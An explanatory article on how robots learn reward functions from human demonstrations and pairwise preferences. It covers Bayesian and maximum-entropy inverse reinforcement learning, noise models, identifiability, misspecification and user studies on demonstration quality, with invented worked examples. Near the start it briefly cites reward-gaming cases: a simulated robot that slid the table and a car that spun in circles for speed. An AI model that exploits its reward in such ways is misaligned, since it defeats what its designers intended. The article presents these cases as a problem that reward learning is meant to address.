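# Teaching robots a reward function by demonstration or by preference: data quality, query efficiency and user evaluations

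## Two ways to teach a robot a reward function

In reward learning, a robot infers what a person wants from what the person does or chooses. It learns a reward function, a rule that gives higher scores to behaviour the person wants more. A planner or a reinforcement learning algorithm (one that improves behaviour by trial and error) can then search for the movements that score highest. One way to learn the reward function is inverse reinforcement learning (IRL), in which the person demonstrates the task and the robot infers the reward function that would explain the demonstrations. The other is preference-based reward learning, in which the robot shows the person two movements at a time and infers the reward function from the ones the person picks.

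An engineer could also write the reward function by hand, but this is harder than it sounds. *Learning Reward Functions by Integrating Human Demonstrations and Preferences* (Palan, Landolfi and colleagues, 2019) recounts two examples. A simulated robot given a simple reward function for sliding a block along a table learned to slide the table instead. A simulated car rewarded for high speed learned to spin in circles.

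Apart from such loopholes, the weights in a reward function are hard to choose. Driving well means trading off following distance, speed, distance from the kerb and pedestrians, and the number of lane changes, and a reward function needs a weight for each. In *Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Abbeel and Ng (2004) say that they can both drive competently but would not trust themselves to specify those weights. They report that, in practice, engineers adjust the reward by hand until the behaviour looks right.

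### A reward built from weighted features

Palan and colleagues used a task in which a Fetch robot (a wheeled base with a seven-jointed arm) must reach a goal on a table without hitting a box in the way. A trajectory is the sequence of states and actions in one complete movement of the arm. A feature is a measured property of a trajectory that the reward may depend on. Their features were the gripper's average distance to the goal, average height above the table and average distance to the box.

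The reward of a trajectory ξ is then a weighted sum:

R(ξ) = w · Φ(ξ)

Here Φ(ξ) is the list of feature values for the trajectory, and w is the list of reward weights, which set how much each feature counts. The next example uses invented figures, leaves out height and gives distances in metres.

| Trajectory | Average distance to goal | Average distance to box |
|---|---|---|
| A: straight to the goal, close past the box | 0.30 | 0.10 |
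| B: to the goal by a detour | 0.40 | 0.35 |
| C: away from the box, never reaching the goal | 0.80 | 0.60 |

Suppose a person's weights are −0.8 for distance to the goal (far is bad) and +0.6 for distance to the box (far is good). Trajectory A scores −0.8 × 0.30 + 0.6 × 0.10 = −0.18. B scores −0.11 and C scores −0.28, so this person prefers B, the detour. Someone who did not mind the box, with weights −1 and 0, would prefer A.

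This set-up assumes that the reward is linear and that somebody has already chosen the features, so the robot only has to learn the weights. If the person also cares how far the arm tilts a cup, but no feature measures tilt, teaching can't add tilt to the reward. The overall size of the weights hardly matters, because doubling them all doesn't change the ranking of trajectories. Palan and colleagues therefore cap the length of the weight vector at 1.

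### What the person does, and what the robot gets

A demonstration is a trajectory the person produces to show the robot what to do. The person might control the arm remotely with a keyboard or joystick (teleoperation) or take hold of it and move it (kinesthetic teaching). Either way, the robot gets a state and an action at every time step. *Learning Reward Functions from Diverse Sources of Human Feedback* (Bıyık, Losey and colleagues, 2020) describes the robot as passive at this stage because it cannot steer the person towards whatever it is still unsure about.

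In a comparison query, the robot shows a person two trajectories and the person picks the better one. The person needs no skill with the controls, and the robot can choose which pair to show. Each answer is a single choice that doesn't indicate why the person made it or how much better that trajectory was.

Both methods differ from imitation learning, in which the robot uses demonstrations to learn a policy, meaning a rule for which action to take in which state, and never forms a reward function. Bıyık (2022) makes this distinction in *Learning Preferences for Interactive Autonomy* but notes that researchers do not agree on the terms. The difference matters when the scene changes. Abbeel and Ng point out that blindly repeating an expert's path down a highway would fail because the traffic is different each time. Likewise, if someone moves the box, an arm that replays the old movement may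 hit it, whereas an arm with the right weights can plan a new detour. Using a reward function does add a step, because a planner or a learning algorithm must turn it into behaviour.

### The noisy chooser

People demonstrate clumsily and sometimes pick the worse of two options. A robot that treated every demonstration and answer as perfect would draw false conclusions from these mistakes, so it needs a model of how people err. The usual one is the Boltzmann model, in which a person may choose any option but is exponentially more likely to choose one with higher reward.

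P(person chooses ξ) = exp(β · R(ξ)) / sum of exp(β · R(ξ′)) over every option ξ′

The rationality coefficient β sets how reliably the person is assumed to demonstrate or choose high-reward behaviour. At β = 0 the person chooses at random, and as β grows, the probability that they choose the best option approaches 1.

With two options, only the difference in reward matters. The person in the example values B 0.07 more than A. The model gives a 67% chance that they pick B if β is 10, and a 97% chance if β is 50. When two rewards are close, the choice is therefore nearly random unless β is very high.

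The same formula serves both methods, as Jeon, Milli and Dragan (2020) explain in detail in *Reward-rational (implicit) choice*. In a comparison, the person chooses between the two trajectories shown. A demonstration is an implicit choice among all the trajectories the person could have produced. It can provide a lot of information because the person has, in effect, rejected a huge number of alternatives that nobody had to list. But the robot never observes this set of options and may get it wrong. If the joystick cannot produce a smooth detour but the robot assumes it can, the robot will count that detour among the movements the person rejected.

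The robot then uses each choice to update its belief, which is a probability distribution over possible reward weights. Following Bayes' theorem, it multiplies the old probability of each set of weights by the chance that a person with those weights would have made this choice, then rescales the results so that they total 1. Suppose the robot is considering only three sets of weights, all equally likely at first, and takes β to be 10. The table gives its belief after the person picks B over A and, separately, after the person demonstrates B when A, B and C were all possible.

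| Candidate weights (goal, box) | Before | After picking B over A | After demonstrating B |
|---|---|---|---|
| −0.8, +0.6: both matter | 33% | 36% | 63% |
| −1, 0: only the goal matters | 33% | 14% | 29% |
| 0, +1: only the box matters | 33% | 50% | 8% |

The comparison lowers the probability of the candidate that ignores the box. It gives no evidence against the candidate that ignores the goal, because A and B both reach the goal, and that candidate's probability even rises. The demonstration nearly eliminates that candidate, since a person who cared only about the box would have produced C. Jeon and colleagues make the same point with a small grid world containing a rug, where a comparison between two paths that both end at the goal gives no information about the goal, while a demonstration rules out rewards on which the goal is bad. However, these numbers use the same β for both kinds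 of teaching, which favors the demonstration, because a person struggling with a keyboard may need a much lower β. Palan and colleagues keep two separate coefficients for this reason.

The denominator in the demonstration formula sums over every possible trajectory, which is usually too many to compute, so researchers approximate it. Palan and colleagues, and later Bıyık and colleagues, give a formula for the belief after demonstrations that omits the denominator, even though its value changes with the weights. In the example, omitting it would wrongly put 99% of the belief on the candidate for which only the box matters, because B has a large raw score under those weights. How much harm the omission does on a real robot depends on how the researchers scale and centre the features.

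The Boltzmann model belongs to a family of models with a long record in psychology and economics, which *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) traces back to work by Thurstone in 1927. Jeon and colleagues derive it from the assumption that a person's choices fall short of the best option by some fixed amount on average. Of the distributions that fit this assumption, the Boltzmann model has the maximum entropy, which means it assumes the least beyond it. A bigger shortfall means a lower β. Neither the model's history nor the derivation shows that people really err in this way, and the survey notes that the model has critics. *The Effect of Modeling Human Rationality Level on Learning Rewards* (2022) reports that setting β too high is especially harmful, because the robot then treats a person's mistakes as evidence of what they want.

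### Origins

The idea of inferring an objective from good behaviour goes back to Kalman's 1964 work on control theory. Ng and Russell brought it into artificial intelligence in 2000 with *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*, and immediately ran into the problem that many different reward functions fit the same behaviour. For example, a reward of zero for everything fits any behaviour. Abbeel and Ng partly sidestepped this problem in 2004. Their algorithm looks for behaviour that scores about as well as the expert's on the expert's unknown reward, but they say it may never recover that reward. In 2007, Ramachandran and Amir's *Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning* kept all the candidate rewards and gave each a probability, which is the approach in the table above. *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Ziebart, Maas and colleagues, 2008) derived a probabilistic model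 from the principle of maximum entropy, motivated by noisy records of real driving.

Learning from comparisons came to robotics a little later. Akrour, Schoenauer and Sebag published an early algorithm in 2012. In 2017, Sadigh and colleagues had the robot construct its own questions by choosing the pair of trajectories that should narrow down the weights most. That year, Christiano and colleagues replaced the short list of weights with a neural network.

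### The 2019 claim, and a way to score it

By 2019 there was a standard account of each method's weaknesses, which Palan and colleagues summarized. IRL struggles in robotics because good demonstrations are hard to get. They call preference-based learning "very inefficient" because the robot has to learn a continuous, high-dimensional function from answers that each pick one of two options. Demonstrations are thus more informative than comparisons but less accurate. They proposed using both, starting with demonstrations, and tested the combination with users against IRL alone.

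Each half of the claim combines separate problems. Palan and colleagues count demonstrations as poor when people struggle to steer a many-jointed arm with a controller that has fewer directions of movement than the arm. They also count cases where the person performs well but wants something else from the robot, such as drivers who would like their autonomous car to drive less aggressively than they do. A better controller would help with the first problem but not the second. The claim that preference learning is inefficient also covers two problems. Each answer gives the robot little information, so it needs many of them, and working out a good question can take a lot of computing, however informative the answer is.

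Testing such claims requires measuring how close the robot has come to the true reward weights. Palan and colleagues use the average cosine similarity between those weights and the robot's belief about them. Later work calls this measure the alignment score.

alignment = average, over weights w drawn from the belief, of (w · w_true) / (‖w‖ ‖w_true‖)

Cosine similarity compares the directions of two lists of weights and ignores their lengths, which do not affect the ranking of trajectories. A score of 1 is a perfect match. A robot that has learned nothing, with its belief spread evenly over all directions, scores 0, and one that has learned the exact opposite of the true weights scores −1.

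If the first of the three candidates in the example is the true one, the score starts at 0.80, since all three are fairly sensible. It rises to 0.91 after the demonstration, then falls to 0.77 after the comparison. The person answered correctly, but the answer also favoured the candidate that ignores the goal. Because one truthful answer can lower the score, researchers average it over repeated runs and follow it across many questions.

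The score can be computed only when the true weights are known. In a simulation, the researcher chooses the weights and has a program give demonstrations and answers based on them. Real people can't list their weights, so studies with people rely on ratings or on how the trained robot performs. A high score also doesn't guarantee that the robot will behave as the person wants. The first two candidates have a fairly high cosine similarity of 0.8, but a robot with the second set of weights would take trajectory A, which passes close to the box the person wanted it to avoid.

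## How inverse reinforcement learning depends on demonstration quality

In IRL, a robot infers the reward function only from demonstrations and a model of how people err. If that model accounts for the mistakes a person actually makes, a few clumsy demonstrations do little lasting harm. If it doesn't, the mistakes distort the reward weights, and more demonstrations of the same kind make the robot more certain of the wrong weights. Even flawless demonstrations leave some doubt about the reward function, because several may explain them equally well.

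### From demonstrations to a belief

Bayesian IRL, Ramachandran and Amir's method, updates the robot's belief about the reward weights one demonstration at a time. The robot starts with a prior, the probability it gives each candidate set of weights before seeing any demonstrations. It multiplies this by the likelihood of each demonstration, which is the probability that a person with those weights would have produced it, and rescales the results so they sum to one. A planner then uses the updated belief to choose new movements.

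Suppose an arm must again reach a goal without hitting a box. This time the two features, progress towards the goal and clearance from the box, each run from 0 to 1, and higher is better. The robot initially considers two sets of weights equally likely. The balanced set gives 0.8 to progress and 0.6 to clearance, and the cautious set gives 0.2 to progress and 0.98 to clearance. These figures are invented.

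| Trajectory | Progress | Clearance | Reward if balanced | Reward if cautious |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: straight to the goal, close past the box | 1.0 | 0.2 | 0.92 | 0.40 |
| B: to the goal by a detour | 0.8 | 0.8 | 1.12 | 0.94 |
| C: well away from the box, far short of the goal | 0.2 | 1.0 | 0.76 | 1.02 |

A person with balanced weights wants B, and a person with cautious weights wants C. If the demonstrator's weights are balanced, C is a clumsy demonstration.

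When β is 5, exp(β × reward) under balanced weights is 99.5 for A, 270.4 for B and 44.7 for C, which add up to 414.6. The likelihood of B is therefore 270.4 / 414.6, or 65%. Under cautious weights, the three values are 7.2, 112.2 and 164.0, which add up to 283.4, so the likelihood of B is 40%.

| Likelihood at β = 5 | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Balanced weights | 24% | 65% | 11% |
| Cautious weights | 3% | 40% | 58% |

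After one demonstration of B, the probability of balanced weights is 65 / (65 + 40), or 62%. After one demonstration of C, it is only 16%. After two Bs and one C, it is 34%, so a single clumsy demonstration outweighs two good ones. This happens because a cautious person would also show B fairly often, which makes it weak evidence, whereas a balanced person would seldom show C.

The robot can protect itself by assuming a noisier teacher. The next table gives its belief in balanced weights for two values of β.

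| Demonstrations | β = 5 | β = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| B | 62% | 51% |
| B, B | 73% | 53% |
| C | 16% | 41% |
| B, B, C | 34% | 43% |

At β = 1 the clumsy demonstration does much less harm, but the robot also learns almost nothing from the good ones. Two perfect detours raise its belief from 50% to 53%.

The robot can plan from this belief by averaging the weights. Because the reward is linear, a trajectory's expected reward under the belief equals its reward under the average weights. After two Bs and one C, the average at β = 5 is about (0.40, 0.85). B then scores 1.00 and C scores 0.93, so the robot still takes the detour, even though it puts two thirds of its belief on the wrong candidate. A robot that planned with only the most probable candidate would choose C.

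The damage may only show up when the scene changes. Suppose someone moves the box right next to the goal, and the arm can either reach past it (progress 0.9, clearance 0.1) or stay back (0.1, 0.9). The balanced person prefers reaching, by 0.78 to 0.62, but under the robot's average weights, staying back scores higher, by 0.81 to 0.45. Similarly, in Palan and colleagues' user study, some IRL-trained robots never reached for the goal once the obstacle was closer.

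In practice, reward weights vary continuously, so the robot can't list every candidate. *Walking the Values in Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) compares its method with PolicyWalk, Ramachandran and Amir's algorithm, which uses Markov chain Monte Carlo. This technique takes a random walk through the possible weights and visits each region in proportion to its probability. The visited weights approximate the robot's full belief about the weights.

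### Maximum-entropy IRL

The maximum-entropy method of Ziebart and colleagues uses the same exponential formula but usually produces a single set of weights. The robot starts with a guess at the weights and computes the average features the formula predicts for a person with those weights. It then adjusts the weights to bring these averages closer to those of the demonstrations, and repeats the process until they match. Many distributions over trajectories could match the demonstrated averages, and *Revisiting Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2020) describes the method's answer as the most non-committal of these.

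In the example, two Bs and one C have an average progress of 0.60 and an average clearance of 0.87. With balanced weights and β = 5, the predicted averages are 0.78 and 0.68, so the first step lowers the weight on progress and raises the weight on clearance. If the length of the weight vector can't exceed 1, the best fit is about 0.44 for progress and 0.90 for clearance, which means that one clumsy demonstration in three has nearly halved the weight on progress.

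Without the cap, the weights would keep growing, because the person never showed A and larger weights keep improving the fit by pushing A's predicted probability towards zero. With so few demonstrations, the robot needs a cap or a prior to stop it from treating an option's absence from the data as strong dislike.

### The sum over everything the person could have shown

The totals 414.6 and 283.4 in the worked example are the normalising sums, the denominators in the Boltzmann formula. Dividing by them measures how much a person with these weights would like the demonstration compared with the alternatives. Weights that give a high score to everything therefore gain no advantage.

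The sum over possible trajectories is easy to compute when there are only three. But an arm with seven joints, each of which can turn forwards, turn back or hold still at each of ten steps, has 3⁷⁰ possible action sequences, or about 2.5 × 10³³. One way to avoid summing over them all is to model a demonstration as a series of small choices. Larian, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Modal, Multi-Environment Machine Teaching for Robust Reward Learning*, write the likelihood as a product over time steps, where each sum covers only the actions available at that step. However, the robot then has to solve a planning problem to find the long-run value of each action, and these values change with each candidate set of weights.

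Palan et al. and Bıyık et al. both leave the normalizing sum out of their belief formulas. They first state that the probability of a demonstration is proportional to exp(β × reward), which is correct for a fixed set of weights. They then use this expression in Bayes' theorem to compare different weights, where the sum no longer cancels because it depends on the weights.

In the example, leaving out the sum multiplies the odds on balanced weights by 414.6 / 283.4, or 1.46, for every demonstration, whatever the person showed. Over three demonstrations this grows to a factor of 3.1, so the belief in balanced weights after two Bs and one C is 61% instead of 34%.

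Omitting the sum favours the right answer here only because of where zero falls on the feature scales. If the robot instead measured progress and clearance relative to their averages over the three trajectories, which are both 0.67, nobody's preferences would change. The formula with the sum would still give 34%, but the formula without it would give 15%.

More data would not correct the error either. Without the sum, and with weights capped at length 1, the belief concentrates around the direction of the average demonstrated features. In the original units, unlimited demonstrations from a cautious person at β = 5 would give weights of about (0.45, 0.89) instead of the true (0.2, 0.98).

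These figures show what the printed formula does in a three-trajectory problem, but not that omitting the sum caused any result in either paper. Palan and colleagues do write out the sum for comparisons, where it has only two terms.

### Random and systematic error

More demonstrations help when the person's errors are random in the way the model expects. A balanced person at β = 5 mistakenly shows A 24% of the time and C 11% of the time. Such a person is about nine times as likely as a cautious one to show A, and about a fifth as likely to show C, so each A shifts the robot's belief toward balanced weights and each C shifts it toward cautious ones. Once the Bs are included, each demonstration roughly doubles the odds on balanced weights in a typical run. The person keeps making mistakes, but the robot can also use their pattern to infer the person's weights.

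Now suppose the person finds the detour hard to steer and plays safe. One in three demonstrations is C, the rest are B, and none are A. The person's weights are still balanced, but the errors are now all in the same direction. The table compares the robot's belief in balanced weights in the two cases.

| Number of demonstrations | Random errors, β = 5 | One C in three, β = 5 | One C in three, β = 1 |
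|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 89% | 34% | 43% |
| 9 | 99.8% | 11% | 31% |
| 30 | over 99.9% | 0.1% | 6% |

When the errors are systematic, every three additional demonstrations halve the odds on the true weights. After three demonstrations, a robot would still be uncertain, but after thirty it would be almost certain of the wrong weights. Lowering β slows this process but does not reverse it, because β sets only the assumed frequency of errors and cannot represent their bias towards caution.

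The multiplication step adds to the problem. Bıyık and colleagues assume that demonstrations are independent once the weights are fixed, meaning that the person does not take earlier demonstrations into account when giving a new one. This lets the robot count each demonstration as fresh evidence. If the person steers badly in the same way every time, the robot counts each repetition as a separate sign of caution.

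Palan and colleagues found in simulation that extra demonstrations could hurt learning. They started their learner with no demonstrations, one or three, then had it ask 25 comparison queries, and repeated each condition eight times. In a simulated lunar lander, three demonstrations worked better than one. In a driving simulator, the extra demonstrations helped only during about the first ten queries. On a simulated Fetch arm, three worked worse than one but better than none.

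Palan and colleagues explain that demonstrations are harder to produce for the arm and therefore worse, so three of them concentrate the learner's belief about the reward further from the truth. That would fit systematic error. But a planning program produced the demonstrations, so the errors were not human, and the experiment did not vary demonstration quality separately from the task. In their later experiments, they used a single demonstration.

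### Several rewards for the same behaviour

Suppose instead that the person demonstrates perfectly and shows B every time. B beats A whenever the weight on progress is at most three times the weight on clearance, and it beats C whenever the weight on clearance is at most three times the weight on progress. Any positive weights with a ratio between 1:3 and 3:1 therefore explain the demonstrations perfectly, and more demonstrations of B would not narrow this range.

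The demonstrations of B don't show whether progress or clearance has the larger weight, which matters in the scene with the box next to the goal. Reaching is the better option there if progress has the larger weight, and staying back is better if clearance does. If the person also demonstrates reaching in this scene, the ratio of the progress weight to the clearance weight must lie between 1:1 and 3:1. Repeating B in the old scene could not have narrowed the ratio to this range.

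In some scenes, no number of demonstrations can reveal how much the person cares about a feature. If the box is so far away that every trajectory has a clearance of 1.0, the clearance term adds the same amount to every reward and cancels when the robot divides by the normalising sum. A formula without the sum would also go wrong here, because the term would not cancel and the robot's belief would still shift.

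Noisy demonstrators are in one respect more informative than perfect ones, provided their mistakes follow the Boltzmann model. How often they make each mistake reveals how much worse the other trajectories are than the best one, whereas a perfect demonstrator reveals only which trajectory is best. Skalse and Abate (2022), in *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, show that with unlimited data, a robot that correctly assumes Boltzmann behaviour can recover how the person ranks all policies. A robot that correctly assumes perfect behaviour can at best recover which policies are optimal.

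The ambiguity is larger when the reward is not limited to a few features. Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021) worked out its exact size in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*. They assume that the reward can take any value for each combination of state and action, and that the person chooses actions noisily while taking future reward into account. With enough observation, the robot learns how often the person takes each action in each state. With n states and k actions, the reward has n × k unknown numbers. The action frequencies in each state must total 1, so they supply only n × (k − 1) independent facts, and n numbers remain free. In a world with 100 states and 4 actions, the robot would learn 300 facts about 400 unknowns.

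Cao and colleagues show that the free numbers correspond to the value of each state, meaning the total reward the person can expect from there on. For any choice of values v, the following reward produces exactly the behaviour the robot saw:

f(s, a) = λ log π(a | s) + v(s) − γ · (average of v over the states that may follow)

Here π(a | s) is the frequency with which the person takes action a in state s, λ sets how noisily the person chooses, and the discount factor γ sets how much less a reward counts for each step it is delayed. The formula describes an everyday difficulty, in that a person who keeps walking to a doorway may like the doorway itself or something in the room beyond it, and their steps look the same in both cases. An observer can tell which it is only if somebody changes what lies beyond the doorway.

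Cao and colleagues prove that demonstrations under two different discount factors, or in two sufficiently different environments, can determine the reward up to an added constant, provided the reward stays the same. *Identifiability and generalizability from multiple experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) gives a test for whether two environments differ enough. With n states, each environment has n unknown state values, which makes 2n unknowns. The two sets of demonstrations must supply 2n − 1 independent equations to leave only the constant undetermined.

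A robot that learns weights for a few fixed features has far fewer unknowns, but the problem remains. Larian and colleagues prove a version of this for linear rewards. Their result depends on the set of feature differences that trajectories in a scene can show. If a second scene can show a difference in a direction the first cannot, even unlimited feedback in the first scene cannot rule out some wrong weights.

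They also tested how much the choice of scenes matters. They generated 50 small grid worlds with the same reward but different layouts and set 10 aside for testing. One teaching algorithm chose worlds and feedback that ruled out as many wrong reward weights as possible, while the baseline spread the same amount of feedback at random. Robots taught by the algorithm behaved optimally in all 10 test worlds, but robots taught at random lost reward there. When the feedback consisted of demonstrations, the algorithm used an average of 4.3 worlds and the baseline 5.2, so the gain did not come from using more worlds.

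The teacher in these tests was a program that had access to the true weights and the layout of every training world and made no mistakes. The experiment therefore shows how far good scenes can reduce ambiguity, but not whether people could choose them. Palan and colleagues doubt that they could, noting that people find it hard to devise an informative set of training scenes and that building several physical ones may take too much time or money.

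### When the model of the teacher is wrong

Real people do not follow the Boltzmann model exactly. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, list some known departures. Most IRL work assumes that people discount future rewards at a constant rate and are neutral towards risk, whereas behavioural research suggests that their discount rate changes with delay and that they are often sensitive to risk. This raises the question of how much a slightly misspecified model of the demonstrator can distort the reward a robot infers.

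Some errors are fairly harmless. Skalse and Abate (2022) assumed that the robot has unlimited data and that the reward can be any function of states and actions. They showed that a robot that assumes Boltzmann behaviour still learns a reward with the right optimal behaviour, as long as the person takes the best actions most often and every other action at least occasionally. This result does not hold for a robot that assumes the person behaves perfectly.

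The person who shows two Bs for every C meets only part of this condition. B is both the best and the most common choice, but A never appears. Skalse and Abate expect such a gap to matter little, because most sensible algorithms would treat an action missing from the demonstrations as merely rare. The robot still settled confidently on the cautious weights, which rank C first, because it had only two candidates to choose from and neither predicts two Bs for every C. Among all weights up to length 1, the best fit was about (0.44, 0.90), which ranks B first but still makes the robot stay back when the box is next to the goal. Skalse and Abate's result is likewise limited to the environment in which the person demonstrated, and they show that none of the standard models can guarantee the right behaviour once the effects of actions change.

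They also prove that a robot that gets only β wrong still learns the correct ranking of all policies. *The Effect of Modeling Human Rationality Level on Learning Rewards* finds that too high a β is especially harmful, which seems to conflict with this proof, but the two results differ in what the robot may adjust. The Boltzmann formula depends only on the product of β and the reward, so weights of (0.8, 0.6) at β = 5 predict the same behaviour as (4, 3) at β = 1. With unlimited data and no limit on the weights, a robot that assumes the wrong β compensates by scaling its weights up or down. If the weights can't exceed length 1, a robot that assumes β = 1 when the truth is 5 would settle near (0.88, 0.48) instead of (0.8, 0.6). With only a few demonstrations, a wrong β also makes the robot too confident or not confident enough, as the figures for β = 5 and β = 1 showed.

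Errors about the person's situation can do more damage. If the controller cannot produce the detour (B), for instance, a balanced person has to choose between A and C, and is more likely to choose C than if B were available. The correct belief in balanced weights after one C is then 24%, but a robot that still includes B in its normalising sum calculates 16%. The effect is modest here, but it can be catastrophic in other cases, according to work by Freedman, Shah and Dragan that Skalse and Abate cite.

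In *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*, Skalse and Abate (2024) measured the error in a learned reward on a scale from 0 to 1, where 0 means that the learned and true rewards rank all policies identically. They found that if the robot assumes even a slightly wrong discount factor, or is slightly wrong about the effects of actions, the error cannot be guaranteed to stay below 0.5, a level at which the two rewards are nearly unrelated.

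A small error in the discount factor the robot assumes can matter a great deal. For example, a reward function might include a bonus for entering a room and a penalty for leaving it, set so that they cancel exactly under the person's discount factor. The bonus then has no effect on behaviour, so the demonstrations cannot rule it out, however large it is. If the robot assumes a slightly different discount factor, the bonus and penalty no longer quite cancel. The difference is a small fraction of the bonus, but if the bonus is large enough, it can outweigh everything the person cares about.

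Small errors in the observed behaviour can make a robot learn a reward that ranks everything backwards. A person who is almost indifferent between their options acts almost at random, and so does a person with the opposite faint preferences. A slight error in the observed frequencies of their actions could therefore make the robot mistake one for the other. Skalse and Abate prove that this can happen under any model in which behaviour changes smoothly with the reward.

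These are worst cases over a very wide range of reward functions, and they do not predict the error a typical robot will make. Skalse and Abate note that limiting the possible rewards may remove some of these cases. If the reward is a sum of a few features over a whole trajectory, as in Palan and colleagues' experiments, the robot has no discount factor to get wrong and usually can't represent a large bonus for entering a room and a matching penalty for leaving it. But the limit only helps if the person's true reward is among those that remain. If the person cares about something no feature measures, the robot will attribute the resulting behavior to the features it has.

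Experiments are somewhat more encouraging than the theorems. Chan and colleagues (2021), cited in Skalse and Abate's longer 2024 article, tried models of human behaviour from psychology in IRL. Wrong models led to large errors in the learned reward, but the errors shrank as the models became more accurate.

Armstrong and Mindermann (2018) proved that demonstrations and a preference for simple explanations are not enough to separate a person's habits from their reward. A person who stays back from the box may want clearance and steer well, or want progress and steer badly, and the demonstrations fit both explanations. To separate habits from reward, the robot needs other evidence, such as a test of how well the person steers or a question about which of two movements they prefer.

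## Where poor demonstrations come from and how methods cope

A demonstration can mislead a robot because the person could not make the arm do what they intended, neglected part of the task, or acted in a way they would not want the robot to copy. All three problems can cause systematic errors, which more demonstrations make worse, but they need different fixes.

### Too few controls for the arm

A joystick has two axes, but a gripper's position and orientation take six numbers to describe. Someone using a single joystick therefore has to switch between at least three modes, and a reach that a hand makes in one sweep becomes a series of short moves with pauses between them. In *WARP-RM*, Yu, Goldberg and colleagues (2026) say that teleoperated demonstrations inevitably include hesitations and recoveries, and they built a reward model to curate such data.

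In kinesthetic teaching, a person demonstrates a task by moving the robot's arm by hand instead of using a joystick. Akgun, Subramanian and Thomaz, in *Novel Interaction Strategies for Learning from Teleoperation*, compared this with teleoperation in an experiment and found that teleoperation was uncomfortable for users and gave inaccurate demonstrations. But kinesthetic teaching may distort the strategies people use to assemble parts, according to work by Muxfeldt and colleagues cited in *Characterizing Input Methods* (2019).

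A recording of the whole movement also keeps every wobble. In a study with 34 people, Akgun and colleagues (2012) compared such recordings with keyframes, a few poses that the person saves and the robot connects. They found the two complement each other and proposed a hybrid. Keyframes leave out the wobbles but also the path between poses, so a feature such as average distance to the box partly reflects a path that the robot filled in and the person never chose.

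Shi, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Hand-centric Human-to-Robot Trajectory Transfer*, compared teleoperation with demonstrations that people gave by hand, without any controls. They filmed people doing 11 tabletop tasks, such as pouring, cutting and wiping a board. Their software detected when the hand was holding an object, converted the human grasp into one for a two-fingered gripper, and had a robot arm follow the path of the wrist. They also collected demonstrations of the same tasks by teleoperation with a virtual-reality headset and hand controllers.

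Ten people then watched pairs of robot clips without knowing which method had produced each clip. Each method had 15 clips per task. The researchers asked them to consider whether the behaviour was reasonable, whether the movement was stable, safe and repeatable, and whether it would make good training data. The raters preferred the hand-video clip in 69.7% of comparisons, or 80.4% excluding ties, which implies they preferred the teleoperated clip in about 17% of all comparisons.

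However, the raters saw only clips of successful runs, although the hand-video trajectories succeeded in 82.5% of replays on average. A motion planner also generated the motion between grasps, so some of the apparent quality may come from the planner.

The preferred movements weren't much better as training data either. Shi and colleagues trained three imitation-learning algorithms on 50 demonstrations per task from each source. The resulting policies succeeded in 386 of 660 trials with hand-video data and 376 with teleoperated data. But on picking and placing, they succeeded in 39 of 60 trials with teleoperated data and only 17 with hand-video data. The experiment did not include reward learning, so it does not show whether the preferred movements would give better reward weights.

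### Features people neglect

Even with good controls, a person has to watch several things at once. *Robots That Know What to Ask* (Merker, Walker and Bobu, 2026) gives the example of someone teaching a robot arm to carry coffee across a cluttered table. The person keeps the cup upright and avoids collisions, but the arm passes a laptop at a different distance each time. Standard IRL treats this inconsistency as a sign that the laptop matters little, but the person may care about it and have been too busy with the cup. Merker and colleagues call a feature underspecified when it matters to the person but the demonstrations did not convey it.

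Direct evidence of such lapses is scarcer than the evidence about controls. In Merker and colleagues' user study, when a robot asked participants to concentrate on one feature, their demonstrations differed more on the others. When it asked about distance to a person, the spread in distance to the laptop was 3.4 times as large as when it gave no guidance. This is consistent with limited attention. But the figure measures the spread between participants' averages, and participants could choose where on the edge of the table to finish, so some of the difference may come from their choice of endpoint.

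### Acting one way and wanting another

Some early work on driving style used IRL to make an autonomous car drive like its owner. *Do You Want Your Autonomous Car To Drive Like You?* (Basu, Yang and colleagues, 2018) tested whether owners would want that. Fifteen students drove a 9.6-mile simulated route with a steering wheel and pedals. In a later session, they rode as passengers through four stretches of driving, each in four styles: their own, an aggressive one, a defensive one and another participant's.

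The students did not know that one of the styles was their own. To hide this, the researchers changed the scenery and the order of the tasks and smoothed out the jitter in the steering. After each stretch, the students rated every style for comfort, safety, everyday use and similarity to their own driving. The researchers used features such as following distance, braking distance and speed in turns to score how defensive each style was.

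Overall, the students preferred a significantly more defensive style than their own (p = 0.012), and nine of the 15 preferred a different style on at least one stretch. On each stretch, 80 to 93% gave their top rating to the style they thought was most like their own, but 46 to 67% had misidentified their own style. Preferred style correlated with perceived own style at 0.86, but perceived own style correlated with actual own style at only 0.40.

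The preference for defensive driving was significant on only two of the four stretches, and on another the students' average choice was more aggressive than their own driving. The test also treated about 60 ratings from 15 people as separate data points, which can make a result look more certain than it is. The students chose among only four styles, in a simulator that did not move, so the study does not show how they would ideally want to be driven. It still gives good reason to doubt that a skilled demonstration reveals what the person wants from the robot.

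People also sometimes avoid risk when taking it would earn them more on average. Kwon, Biyik and colleagues (2020), in *When Humans Aren't Optimal*, asked 50 people online which of two towers of cups they would build with a robot. The stable tower earned 20 points and never fell. The unstable tower earned 105 points but collapsed 80% of the time, for an average of 21 points. Most people chose the stable tower. Ten people then built towers with a real robot. They were encouraged to earn as many points as possible, and they chose the stable tower in 75% of trials.

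No value of the rationality coefficient β can explain this if the reward is the average number of points. At β = 0 the Boltzmann model gives each tower a 50% chance, and any higher value makes the unstable one the more likely choice. The model therefore allows for people choosing the worse option up to half the time, but no more often than that.

Kwon and colleagues found the same pattern when they asked 30 people what they would do at a yellow light. Running a red light would cost $500, while stopping meant a fine for returning a rental car late. Most people chose to stop even when the light had only a 5% chance of turning red, although accelerating was the better bet. When one option was better by a wide margin, people chose it 93% of the time, so the bias appeared mainly in close decisions.

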